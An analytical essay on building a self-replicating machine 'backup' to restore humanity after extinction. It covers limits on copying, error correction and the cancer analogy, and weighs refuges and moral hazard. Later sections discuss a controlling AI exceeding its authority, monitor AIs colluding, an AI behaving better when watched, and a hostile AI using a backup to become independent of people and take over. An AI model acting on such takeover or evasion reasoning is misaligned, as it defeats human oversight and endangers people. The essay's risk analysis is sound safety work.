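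Reser explains the continuity of a mind by comparing it to the Earth's population, in which many people die and some are born each year but most remain to influence what comes next. If machines brought people back after an extinction, the old and new populations would have no people in common, though the overlap of knowledge might be nearly complete. Szocik's demand for witnesses is also a demand for overlap. An AI that had worked among people for decades before the catastrophe would provide some of that overlap, since it could tell the children about people it had dealt with itself.

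The roboticist Hans Moravec went further in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would learn from us, outgrow us and eventually take our place. In the succession he described, people are still alive to teach the machines, but a backup might have only an archive to learn from. The comparison also assumes that the machines would be much like us. Parents accept that their children will turn out differently partly because they share so much with them, whereas a factory that spread across the Moon might share nothing with us except its origin.

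A backup could also carry particular people instead of their descendants, if their minds could outlast their bodies. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a 1994 Scientific American essay by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, argues that they will, because we will engineer replacement bodies and brains and live longer in them. Szocik suggested that copying minds into computers might be more ethical than sending embryos. Edwards replies that there is no evidence it can be done, and that digital minds would not last long enough to found new settlements. The second point is hard to reconcile with his own plan, which relies on the AI in his craft working after thousands or millions of years. He accepts that uploaded people could make good witnesses.

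Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (giving AI the goals people intend it to have), examined the general problem in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He writes that a future shaped by AI might be good because the AI shares our values, or because it flourishes on its own terms in a way we could be glad about. He calls an AI a "good successor" if handing it the future would be reasonable. This standard is stricter than asking whether the AI's welfare matters, since a being can deserve kind treatment and still be a poor successor. One of his arguments, based on reciprocity, is for favouring successors who would have been as generous to us if our positions had been reversed.

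Christiano guessed that successors of this second kind might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align AI, but said that further thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. He was considering AI that displaces living people, so his comparison is harsher than it would be for a backup. After extinction, handing the future to machines would deprive no one of it, unless people could still be restored. An AI that would be a bad replacement for humanity might therefore be an acceptable caretaker of an empty planet, provided that it left any frozen human material intact.

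It would still matter whether the AI could feel anything. If value lies in conscious experience, a machine civilisation without it would have no value in itself, and one full of miserable minds would be worse than none at all. Reser hopes that his design might produce artificial consciousness, but there is no accepted test that would confirm it. Someone who values conscious experience should therefore prefer to restore creatures whose feelings are much less in doubt. On this view, seeds and animal embryos, such as those planned for the Lunar Ark, would be worth preserving even if humans never returned.

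The view that humanity's own decisions deserve respect is the hardest to reconcile with building a backup early. *Survival of humanity, transhumanism, and space exploration* (2024) describes long-term survival as a minimum shared ethic among transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform human beings, and compares it with other philosophical views. Not everyone shares this ethic, and Edwards acknowledges that some people would rather leave the future Earth to other species. Respecting humanity's decisions would mean that the machines do what people agreed to before they died, keep other possibilities open, and let any restored humans change the plan or switch it off.

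The five lists overlap a good deal. A tank of embryos is small beside a 100-tonne factory, and an archive is smaller still, so a backup built for progress could carry both with little extra mass. The conflict would come later, because a machine industry that kept expanding could use up the land, water and ores that the children would need. If it expanded for a thousand years while the womb research went on, there might be nowhere left to raise them.

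## Could copying stay within limits with nobody watching?

Even without a malfunction, machines could overrun the land that restored people would need. If the builders set no limit on copying, or set it too high, the machines would multiply as instructed until they ran out of space or ore.

Copying errors could have the same result without anyone intending it. When an error changes a machine's program or body, the machine passes the change on to its copies. If the change makes those copies reproduce faster, they come to outnumber the others through natural selection. Suppose a backup maintains 100 machines, each of which builds one replacement every ten years and then wears out. If the limit failed in one machine, so that it and its descendants each built two replacements, its descendants would number 128 after 70 years and more than a million after 200.

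The AI in charge might also depart from its instructions. The machines could then work properly and copy their programs without error while building something nobody had authorised. Protection against copying errors would not prevent this, because it preserves bad instructions as well as good ones.

### The argument over self-copying probes

Most of the debate about copying errors comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1980 Tipler argued that self-copying probes from any older civilisation should have reached us by now, so there probably isn't one. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that such probes were too much like viruses for anyone to build, according to Centauri Dreams, because they would endanger their makers and every species they met. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*,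 says Sagan and Newman feared that a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their home world, or to keep copying until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

Tipler had already conceded in his 1980 paper that probes could mutate, but he argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight. They could build in restrictions so basic that a mutated probe would never work. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. This is a number calculated from the whole program, and it almost always changes if any part of the program does. A new machine could be designed not to start if the number was wrong.

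Other scientists were not reassured. In 1982 *Physics Today* printed letters about Tipler's argument under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that the machines would mutate as living things do, because no template guarantees a perfect copy and cosmic rays would keep altering them. He expected a wise society to keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light-years) of home. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj thought the machines would eventually consume one another for parts, since a machine is a richer source of them than any asteroid. They added that an error-free machine would need infinite energy.

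Benford was right that no copying process is perfect. Perfect copying would require infinite energy, but nobody needs perfection. Ellery and Eiben report in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that the error rate falls exponentially as the resources for error correction grow linearly, so it is practical to make errors very rare.

The cannibalism objection is more relevant to a backup than it was to probes. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand argued in 2005 that mutant predators would slow a wave of probes by feeding on it. Wiley replies that predators could never catch probes all travelling outwards at top speed. A backup's machines would be confined to a few sites, unable to escape, and would routinely strip one another for parts. An error in the rule for classifying machines as dead would probably destroy the backup long before it threatened anything else.

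Universe Today's *David Kipping has a new take on the existence of advanced life* describes the astronomer's model of "artificial infections", which include self-replicating machines. If destructive infections began at a significant rate, they should have spread through most of the universe by now, yet we exist. This is only weak evidence that copying can be kept within limits. Infections might be rare because engineers control them well, but also because nobody dares to build them or because nobody else exists. Our survival is also a biased sample, since astronomers can only observe from planets that no infection has consumed.

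### Does the comparison with cancer hold?

Wiley uses the human body to argue that copying on a huge scale can be safe. Exploring the galaxy would take about 10¹¹ copies, one for each star. A body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. He concludes that the galactic project should carry about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk, even if engineers do no better than evolution. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) attributes around 30% of deaths in developed countries to cancer, so the project's risk would be about three in a million.

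The calculation assumes that copying a machine is as unlikely to go wrong as dividing a cell. By its figures, only about three cell divisions in 10¹⁷ lead to a fatal cancer, but nobody knows the equivalent rate for a machine. If one copy in a billion became dangerous, a galactic project would produce about a hundred dangerous probes, while a backup that made only 4,000 copies would have a four-in-a-million chance of producing one. A backup is therefore much safer relying on a small number of copies than on the assumption that machines copy as reliably as cells divide.

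There is also biological evidence that risk may not rise in proportion to the number of divisions. Larger members of a species tend to get more cancer, but Ellery notes that larger species do not, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox. Big animals probably evolved better defences. If so, the risk depends mainly on the quality of the defences, and Wiley's factor of 100,000 is a poor guide to the risk for machines with different defences.

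A cell usually needs several separate mutations to become cancerous, because it has several checks on growth. A machine with a single copy counter could start copying without limit after one fault. Its builders could add more checks. If three independent checks each failed once in 10,000 copies, all three would fail together once in 10¹² copies. However, some tumours begin with damage to the DNA repair system. Ellery says this damage can raise the mutation rate by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. A fault in the device that inspects new machines would similarly raise the rate of faults in a backup, because any other fault could then go undetected.

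According to one theory that Ellery mentions, cells divide by default and the body has to hold them back. Machines have a clear advantage here because engineers can design them to build nothing unless several conditions are met. Most faults would then stop copying rather than let it continue unchecked.

The consequences are harder to compare, because a tumour dies with its patient but nothing similar would end a runaway population of machines. Wiley is also defending probes built by a civilisation at least a thousand years ahead of ours, and he accepts that the worries are reasonable for present human technology. A backup built this century would be closer to the case he calls reckless, in which a society slightly more advanced than ours adds self-replication to an otherwise ordinary probe.

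### Manufacturing without free-roaming replicators

Keeping the ability to copy out of individual machines may avoid much of the problem. K. Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued for this in their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) sums up the paper's message as being that systems that don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing (building with molecules). "Grey goo" is the popular name for tiny replicators that multiply until they have consumed everything. Ellery cites an estimate that runaway replication on Earth would raise the temperature by at least 4 °C within two years. People would notice that at once, but after an extinction a machine would have to detect the warming and act on it.

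The same principle works at the scale of ordinary factories. In NASA's lunar design, the excavators and repair robots couldn't reproduce by themselves; only the whole 100-tonne factory could. A mutant robot that wandered off would eventually wear out. A backup built this way could still copy itself, but only in a few places, and an inspector could guard each of them.

Ellery and Eiben consider a stricter version in which one central plant makes every machine and can shut down all reproduction. They reject it as impractical because it gives up exponential growth, the main attraction of self-replication for anyone who wants to industrialise the Moon. A backup needs exponential growth much less once it is large enough to maintain itself, so this objection mostly disappears. However, a single plant could be lost to one fire or flood. Three plants, each allowed to rebuild another only after its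 destruction, would be a reasonable compromise, provided that each could distinguish a destroyed plant from one whose radio had failed.

Whether a machine can copy itself is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two imaginary molecular factories. One snaps together ready-made blocks and could fairly easily build another like itself. The other makes the blocks from simple chemicals and would need perhaps a hundred times as much machinery before it could copy itself, but it would be far more useful to a hostile government. By this reasoning, Cornell's robots made of cubes were harmless replicators because people supplied the cubes. The danger depends more on closure, meaning how much of what it needs a machine can make for itself, and a backup for humanity needs as much closure as possible.

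### Ellery's safeguards

Ellery has thought in more detail than most about how to restrain his planned lunar factory. He and Eiben compare this to defending a warship from aircraft, where each layer of defence deals with whatever gets past the one before it.

The generation limit is modelled on telomeres, the stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of human chromosomes. They get shorter each time a cell divides, and after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. In Ellery's design, a machine keeps its program in magnetic core memory, an old and durable technology that stores each bit in a small magnetised ring. The memory has a tail of blank rings. Before building a copy, the parent removes one ring from its tail, and the new machine starts with a tail of the same reduced length. When the rings run out, copying ends. Ellery prefers this to a software counter because removing a physical object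 is more robust.

If each machine builds two copies per cycle and keeps working, the population triples each time, so 13 cycles turn one machine into about 1.6 million. After 24 cycles there would be about 280 billion. (Ellery gives 424 billion, which appears to be the sum of the totals after every cycle and so counts surviving machines repeatedly.)

A parent that builds two copies per cycle needs a second counter to stop it after the second copy, and this counter is the design's weak point. If it sticks, the parent can go on building without losing another ring. Ellery compares this with cancer, because 85 to 90% of human tumours switch on an enzyme that lengthens telomeres again. Most of the rest rebuild a telomere by copying from another one, apparently with machinery that evolved to repair DNA. That second route is a worrying precedent for a backup, because a maintenance robot that found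 rings missing from a memory could easily treat them as damage and put them back.

Core memory is also bulky. In the 1960s a cubic metre held about a million bits, so the 10¹² bits that NASA thought a lunar factory might need would fill a cube 100 metres on a side. The rings could protect the counter and a small core program, but the rest of the instructions would have to be stored in denser memory that is easier to alter.

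As a last resort, each machine would carry a computer virus that activates if the machine starts a third copy in one cycle. The virus would reset the machine's neural networks so that they could only report their own settings, leaving the machine unable to control anything. Cutting the connections would be easier, but metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect them. The virus is itself a risk to a backup, because a design fault that triggered it by mistake could disable every machine.

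Withholding a scarce material is a simpler method. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so Ellery and Eiben would send salt from Earth and stop sending it if the machines multiplied too far. Without salt, the factory could no longer make certain magnets, clear glass or silicone, or replenish the bath in which it extracts metals. A second control, on the Moon, would restrict the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid ores. Both methods depend on someone deciding to refuse a delivery. If humans went extinct, the salt would stop coming whether or not the machines had multiplied too far. A backup on Earth could get salt from the sea.

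Engineers would set the machine's neural weights, the connection strengths that determine what a neural network does, before launch so that its behaviour stayed known. Fixing the weights would also prevent the machine from learning. Ellery and Eiben admit to a "quandary" here, because home-made circuits vary slightly and need some adjustment to work properly. Their demonstration used only two artificial neurons, which steered a small robot around obstacles on a desk.

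Restricted communication means the machines can receive messages but not send them to one another, so they can't combine their computing power. Ellery and Eiben say little about how this would work. In a backup, a robot that couldn't transmit also couldn't report that it had broken down. A parent also still has to transmit a program to its copy.

Error-correcting codes are the best developed of the safeguards. They add extra bits to a program so that a reader can find and repair mistakes. If each bit has a chance $R$ of being copied wrongly and the program has $L$ bits, the fraction of perfect copies is

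$$F=e^{-RL}$$

Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of 10⁻⁹ and that 10⁻¹⁵ would be desirable. For a program of 10¹² bits, the first rate means about 1,000 errors in every copy, and the second means one faulty copy in a thousand. Even a crude error-correcting code can do better than the second rate. If the machine stores three copies of the program and takes a majority vote on each bit, a bit comes out wrong only when at least two of its three stored copies are wrong. If errors strike the stored copies independently, the probability of this is about $3R^2$, where $R$ is the error rate per bit. At the routine rate, only about three in a million new copies of the program would then contain any error. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that such codes slowed evolution "rather than halted it", but for a few thousand copies that could be enough.

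The codes protect the program but not the tools. A factory that checks its new gauges against its old ones will pass on small inaccuracies. If each generation adds a random error of a thousandth of a millimetre, the typical error after 40 generations is about six thousandths, which could ruin a precise bearing. These errors are more likely to stop the factories from copying themselves than to make them copy beyond their limits. A sealed set of original gauges would help keep the errors from building up.

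| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | Does it need a living supervisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Generation limit | Runaway growth | No, unless the work is unfinished when the limit arrives |
| Stored virus | Copying after the counter fails | No |
| Withheld material | Runaway growth from any cause | Yes, to decide when to stop supplies |
| Fixed weights | Unplanned changes in behaviour | No |
| Receive-only communication | Machines pooling their abilities | Partly, because somebody has to send the orders |
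| Error-correcting codes | Mutations in the program | No |

Ellery concluded that error-correcting codes would suit an interstellar probe but withheld materials would not. The same applies to a backup, which is also out of reach of anyone who could cut off its supplies. In an editorial from the same year, *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, he adds that runaway copying calls for several layers of protection that nobody has yet explored.

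### When the limit ends the backup

A strict limit on copying is reassuring in a lunar industry, where people can order another set of machines. In a backup with nobody to order more, the limit determines when the machines run out. If each machine lasts ten years and copying is limited to 40 generations, the backup ends after about 400 years, even if the work is going well and the children are half grown.

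The same limit does little to prevent overgrowth. If every machine built two successors before wearing out, 40 generations would produce about a trillion machines. Each extra generation adds ten years to the backup's life but doubles the number of machines that could exist at the end. Allowing each machine only one successor would prevent this, but then the population could never recover from losses. With a 5% failure rate per generation, 100 machines would dwindle to about 13 over 40 generations.

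A fixed stock of some essential part would suit a backup better. Keeping 100 machines in service for 400 years takes about 4,000 replacements, so the builders could supply 5,000 controller chips that the factory can't make. The machines could replace any losses, in any order, but could never build more than 5,000 machines in total. Incomplete closure is a serious weakness in most of the engineering, but here it limits copying. This scheme would fail if the chips decayed in storage or the AI learned to make them.

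Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, also favours bounded copying. He calls full self-replication a "strong and dangerous requirement" and thinks that repair, scavenging and modular spares could replace much of it. But he assumes that the civilisation that launches the machines can still shut down each site, whereas a backup would have to work after that civilisation was gone.

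Fixed weights cause a similar conflict. The builders can't know what will kill everyone, what the climate will be like afterwards or which parts will fail first, and machines that never learn would repeat the same mistake at every site. One compromise would let each machine learn during its lifetime but give its copies the original weights, so that changes in behaviour couldn't build up over generations. Machines would then have to pass on useful discoveries through written records, which a separate checker could examine. Ellery and Eiben doubt that engineers can steer learning or evolution reliably, and warn that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of safety. Their warning applies to this compromise too, since a bad idea can spread through documents as well as weights.

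A deadline can work because the machines only have to last until there are people again, who can then decide whether to renew permission. Suppose rebuilding an industry took 100 years, developing a working artificial womb took another 200, and the first children took 20 to grow up. There would be adults by year 320, with 80 years to spare. The counter need not run while the backup is dormant, because it counts copies, not years.

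This works if the planet is habitable or soon will be, but not for the plan in which robots spend several thousand years repairing the climate before they thaw any embryos. If each machine lasts ten years, 3,000 years would take 300 generations. The builders would have to choose between a limit so high that it hardly restricts copying and a real chance that copying stops too early.

Renewal would also put a heavy burden on the first adults. Machines would have raised them, taught them everything they knew and then asked them for permission to continue. The choice would only be real if they could survive after saying no, so the machines should give them tools and teach them to farm well before the deadline. It is also hard to design a lock that an untrained 20-year-old can open but a capable robot can't.

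### Would the controlling AI keep to its instructions?

Counters and codes protect against accidents, but the AI running the factory could deliberately get round them, because it would direct the robots that could refit a missing ring. Wiley sees intelligence as a further protection, because a brilliant probe would recognise when one of its offspring was severely abnormal. He proposes that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans running amok like this, we should dismiss the idea for probes too. This assumes that a machine clever enough to run the mission would also be wise, but a very able controller that had misread its instructions would just carry out the mistake more effectively.

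Some of Tipler's critics had noticed this danger. In the Physics Today letters, Benford warned that a malfunction could change the machines' motivations, and Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos asked in passing how anyone could guarantee that the machines wouldn't turn on their makers. A checksum can't provide that guarantee, because it shows only that a program is unchanged, not what the program will do.

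Nobody can yet say how often an AI controller running mines and nurseries would exceed its authority, but even a low rate would matter over centuries. If it did so in one of every 1,000 large tasks and carried out 100 a year, it would exceed its authority about 40 times in 400 years. People can switch off an AI that oversteps, but nobody would be left to switch off a backup's controller.

A second AI could watch the first, but it should be a different model, since copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems. The builders would also have to stop the two from cooperating to break the rules, which is hard when they must exchange messages to run a factory.

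Copying would be safer if the controller could not directly authorize it. A simple, fixed device at each plant could release one controller chip for each worn-out chip that a robot returned, plus a small reserve for losses, and no more, whatever reasons the AI gave. The AI could still break into the chip store, so the builders would need to know how often it would try. They could run the plant for years with people present, give the AI good reasons to exceed its quota, and count the attempts. Even a record of no attempts would leave some doubt, because an AI that could tell it was being watched might behave better than it would alone.

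## Would building the backup make extinction more likely?

If a backup's own controller broke its rules while people were still alive, they could probably shut it down. A hostile AI elsewhere could be a greater danger, because it would have a use for a factory that runs without people. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that a remedy for extinction does more harm than good.

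### Human dependence as a brake on AI

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a project that studies the effects of advanced AI, objects in an essay that if this happened today, the AI would soon fail too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. It estimates that a graphics chip lasts five to seven years, after which the AI would need replacements from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Byrnes's estimate of decades would give the AI longer, but it would still have to make chips eventually.

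The AI might learn to do all this work itself, but it would have to practise first or risk its future on untested skills. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would detect it lying about its goals. Dependence on people therefore gives the AI a reason to wait, and gives people a chance of some warning. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed every last person, and suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency.

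A backup would weaken both protections. It would contain the machines and power needed to keep computers running without people, and its AI would be authorised to practise using them. Learning to repair a chip plant would no longer be a warning sign, because it would be part of the AI's job. AI Impacts cites designing von Neumann probes as an example of a test that would obviously be dangerous to give an AI.

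The builders would also save a hostile AI a lot of work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that secretly takes over one country and has robots build more robots there, probably underground, for about a year. Other countries might discover the project and attack it before it was finished. A backup's builders would do this openly and with public support. They would also make the system durable, remote and hard to destroy, which is what a hostile AI would want.

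In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, lists four things an AI would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt it as a goal, control the weapons or factories that could bring it about, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating without human support. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. A working backup could make it possible for an AI to operate without human support.

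### Reasons the brake may matter less

A hostile AI's need for human workers would restrain it, but companies may remove that restraint even if nobody builds a backup. Cotra thinks they will probably automate the whole AI industry within about a decade. If so, a backup finished afterwards would give a hostile AI little that it couldn't get from ordinary industry. Lee expects companies to leave the last few per cent of many jobs to people. In that case the AI would still need those workers, and the builders of a backup would have a reason to replace them that most companies lack.

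Cotra also expects a period when it is unclear whether the last few human workers are replaceable. A hostile AI with long-term goals would have good reason to wait during that period before acting against people. If the backup then passed a long test with no people on site, the AI would no longer have that reason to wait.

An isolated backup might be too small or too slow to help a hostile AI. A 100-tonne factory on the Moon couldn't maintain the world's data centres. But the AI wouldn't need to save every copy of itself. If it could wait for the factory to grow, one copy running on the backup's stored chips might be enough. Slow growth would protect people only if some of them were still able to fight back. Isolation is better protection than small size, but any link that carried updates to the backup could also let an AI in.

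An AI might also kill everyone without securing its own survival. AI Impacts compares this to murder-suicide among people, and accepts that its main argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI could also attack too early because it overestimated its abilities. In these cases, the AI's dependence on humans would not have stopped it, so a backup would not make the attack more likely. One commenter thought the essay had overstated the AI's difficulties because it did not try to solve them from the AI's point of view. If so, dependence on humans is a weaker deterrent than it seems, even for an AI that wants to survive.

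Dependence on people does even less to stop an AI from taking power. Cotra thinks AI systems could control the world while still relying on people for important physical work. The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, its reply to Vermeer. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI could similarly take control without killing many people, then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

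Even after such a takeover, the AI would have a reason to keep some people alive for as long as it needed their work. A backup could shorten that period, so it would be dangerous even if it were much too slow to help with a sudden attack.

### Which catastrophes would leave machines but no people?

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, sorts catastrophes by whether a shelter full of trained people would make a difference. In his account, a shelter helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when others can't. A machine backup for extinction would help only in a rarer case, where everyone in every shelter, submarine and remote village also died.

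**An engineered pandemic** is the scenario that most favors building the machines, because it would leave them and most of the world's industry undamaged. But they would be needed only if it killed almost everyone. Vermeer calculates that a disease with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team thought that a combination of germs could probably be made nearly 100% lethal, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Beckstead adds that an attacker would have to make a special effort to infect the more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples.

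Estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered germ vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* cites one study that calls the risk "extremely low" and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the coming century. A critic has argued that Ord's figure is too high.

The cause of the extinction could also prevent the recovery. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those in all known life. They warned that such bacteria could probably get past the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. The bacteria would endanger restored children and their crops, though not the machines. The machines would have to find a defence or keep people in sealed habitats.

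**Nuclear war** would probably leave people alive and destroy much of the industry that a backup on Earth might salvage. Vermeer's team judged that even using all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely not cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model in which a war between the United States and Russia kills over 5 billion people, mostly through famine, and another that predicts less soot and a milder outcome. Billions would survive even in the first model, so starting the backup would be a false activation.

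A cobalt bomb might be an exception. It would spread radioactive cobalt-60, which has a half-life of 5.26 years, so its radiation would take about 53 years to fall to a thousandth of its original level. Machines in a bunker could wait that long far more easily than people with a year's food. However, Beckstead found no public record of anyone building such a bomb, and thinks one would be very unlikely to spread the material evenly enough to kill everyone.

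**An asteroid impact** would damage a backup on Earth mainly through dust, which could make solar panels nearly useless for years. Machines with another power source might survive if they were far enough from the impact, and machines on the Moon would be unaffected. But the risk is tiny. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 that one of this size will hit Earth in the next century. Most asteroids of this size are much smaller than the 10 km one linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs, and some researchers think people would survive even another impact that large.

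**A hostile AI** is the largest risk on Ord's list, and the one a backup suits least. He puts it at 1 in 10 this century, more than half of his total of about 1 in 6 for all existential catastrophes. Many AI researchers consider such an outcome highly unlikely, although at least 38% in a survey of 2,778 gave it a probability of 10% or more. Beckstead thinks a powerful hostile AI would have little trouble destroying anyone in a shelter. It could probably destroy or take over a backup too.

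The backup could still help if the AI killed everyone and then failed for lack of power and spare parts. An isolated machine that the AI had never reached could wait for it to stop and then begin restoring people. This would work only if the AI couldn't use the backup to keep itself running. Isolation would therefore protect the machines and also help keep the AI dependent on people, which would give it a reason not to kill them.

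Vermeer's other route to extinction is the release of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, which could make the whole Earth too hot for people and would remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The machines might survive in a cool bunker, but they couldn't raise anyone until the heat passed or they removed the gases.

### Refuges, food and prevention

Refuges keep people alive, so they avoid most of the unsolved problems in restoring humanity. Their occupants could repair machines, raise children and decide what to do next. Refuges would also help a hostile AI much less than a machine backup would, because a bunker doesn't provide an industry that can run without people.

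Existing shelters and submarines already offer some refuge from a catastrophe. Beckstead reports that Switzerland has enough shelter space for its whole population, with four and a half months of food. US nuclear submarines usually carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) argues that military submarines or vessels based on them would be a very cost-effective refuge because they can supply their own power, oxygen and fresh water for years.

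In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) stress that refuges for longer disasters should be isolated and self-sufficient. A refuge in space would be exceptionally isolated but very expensive, so they suggest adding it to missions already planned for science or commerce. If people and machines shared a site, the people could repair the machines, at least while the people survived.

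A refuge might have to be small. Beckstead cites an argument that 100 people would be enough, since fewer than that founded the populations of the Americas and Polynesia, though the group would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth. The economist Robin Hanson argued that such a small group couldn't maintain modern machinery and would have to start again with hunting or simple farming. He therefore suggested filling refuges with people who already live that way. Hanson's argument would be weaker if robots could do most of their own maintenance.

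Beckstead is fairly sceptical of refuges too. In a food crisis or social collapse, the people and supplies in refuges would be a tiny fraction of what remained outside. Their main advantage might be keeping skilled people, food and tools together in a group that could cooperate. *Islands as refuges for surviving* notes that authors who studied the problem found most catastrophes either too small or too large for refuges to help.

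Beckstead suspects that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, more widespread survival skills and supplies, or tests of ways to expand food production quickly would do more good. He doesn't calculate this, but these measures would also help in the many disasters that fall short of extinction, when a machine backup should do nothing.

A simple model shows how the comparison works. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a scheme with three layers of defence, which are preventing a catastrophe, responding before it spreads, and being resilient enough for some people to survive. If $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the chances that each layer fails when it is needed, the expected loss from extinctions that spare the machines is

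$$L=f_1f_2f_3(1-bv)$$

Here $b$ is the chance that the backup then works, and $v$ is the value of what it achieves as a fraction of the value of human survival. If $b$ is 10% and $v$ is 0.5, the backup reduces the loss by 5%. Making any one of the earlier layers fail 5% less often would reduce the loss by the same amount and save people who were already alive.

The backup would have to be cheap to compete with efforts to prevent extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger wanted even their lunar archive to be cheap enough not to take money from those efforts. A self-replicating factory would compete for far more of the same engineers and funds.

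### Would a backup make people careless?

Economists call it moral hazard when insurance makes people less careful about preventing a loss. For example, someone with fire insurance may spend less on preventing fires because the insurer will pay for most of the damage. A machine backup differs because nobody alive at the time of an extinction would benefit from it, so people would still have every selfish reason to avoid dying.

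But people who care mainly about the long future might worry less about extinction if they thought machines could reverse it. A company or government could also use the backup as an excuse for a dangerous project. No experiment seems to have tested either effect. The closest evidence concerns proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, which critics fear would reduce efforts to cut emissions. Lin's *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?* reviews the psychology of risk and concludes that such proposals probably would.

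Experiments give this fear little support. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) gave 2,284 Americans short texts. Each person read about reflecting sunlight, ordinary ways to limit climate change, or racism. Participants could then give money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities and follow links to climate petitions, and they answered questions about a carbon tax and their own emissions. Reading about reflecting sunlight made no significant difference, and further tests suggested that any effect was too small to be meaningful.

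A much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, found similar results. According to *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*, messages about geoengineering mostly did not change support for a large environmental charity, except when the messengers or wording were extreme. Earlier studies had mixed results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one in which people became less supportive of cutting emissions and another in which they became more supportive of a carbon tax.

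Evidence from other fields is less reassuring. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data to study mask mandates in US states and counties. Under the mandates, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often, though the study couldn't tell whether this increased infections overall. However, *Give PrEP a chance* reports that later research disproved a well-known 1975 claim that car safety rules saved no lives because drivers took more risks.

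Belief that technology will rescue us may be a closer parallel to a backup. The British Psychological Society's *Want people to care about the environment?* describes an experiment in which people who read an article about scientific progress reported weaker environmental attitudes than people who read one casting doubt on it. This supports the worry that a backup would make people careless, but reported attitudes are weaker evidence than the donations and clicks in the climate experiments.

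All these studies are about members of the public. Far fewer people make decisions about dangerous germs or AI systems, and they could react quite differently. Researchers could give officials and laboratory managers a budget for preventing extinction, tell half of them about a realistic backup, and see whether that half spent the money differently. Even after someone built a real backup, its effect would be hard to measure, because there would be no second world without the backup for comparison. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* makes the same point about cooling the Earth.

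### A break-even test

The expected benefit of a backup has to be larger than the harm from any extra extinctions it causes:

$$p\times b\times v>q$$

Here $p$ is the chance of an extinction that the machines survive, and $q$ is the extra risk of extinction from building them. The other two terms are the same as before. All the probabilities should cover the same period, such as a century. The test leaves out cost, so a backup that passes could still be a poor use of money.

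Suppose $p$ is 1%, $b$ is 10% and $v$ is 0.5. The left side is then 0.0005, so the backup must add less than 1 in 2,000 to the risk of extinction. These numbers are illustrative, and so are the others in this table:

| Assumptions | $p$ | $b$ | $v$ | $q$ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| High pandemic risk | 1 in 30 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 in 600 |
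| Natural disasters only | 1 in 8,700 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 in 174,000 |
| Unreliable machines | 1% | 1% | 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Very reliable machines | 1% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 in 400 |
| Result nearly as good as survival | 1% | 10% | 0.9 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Result worth little | 1% | 10% | 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 |

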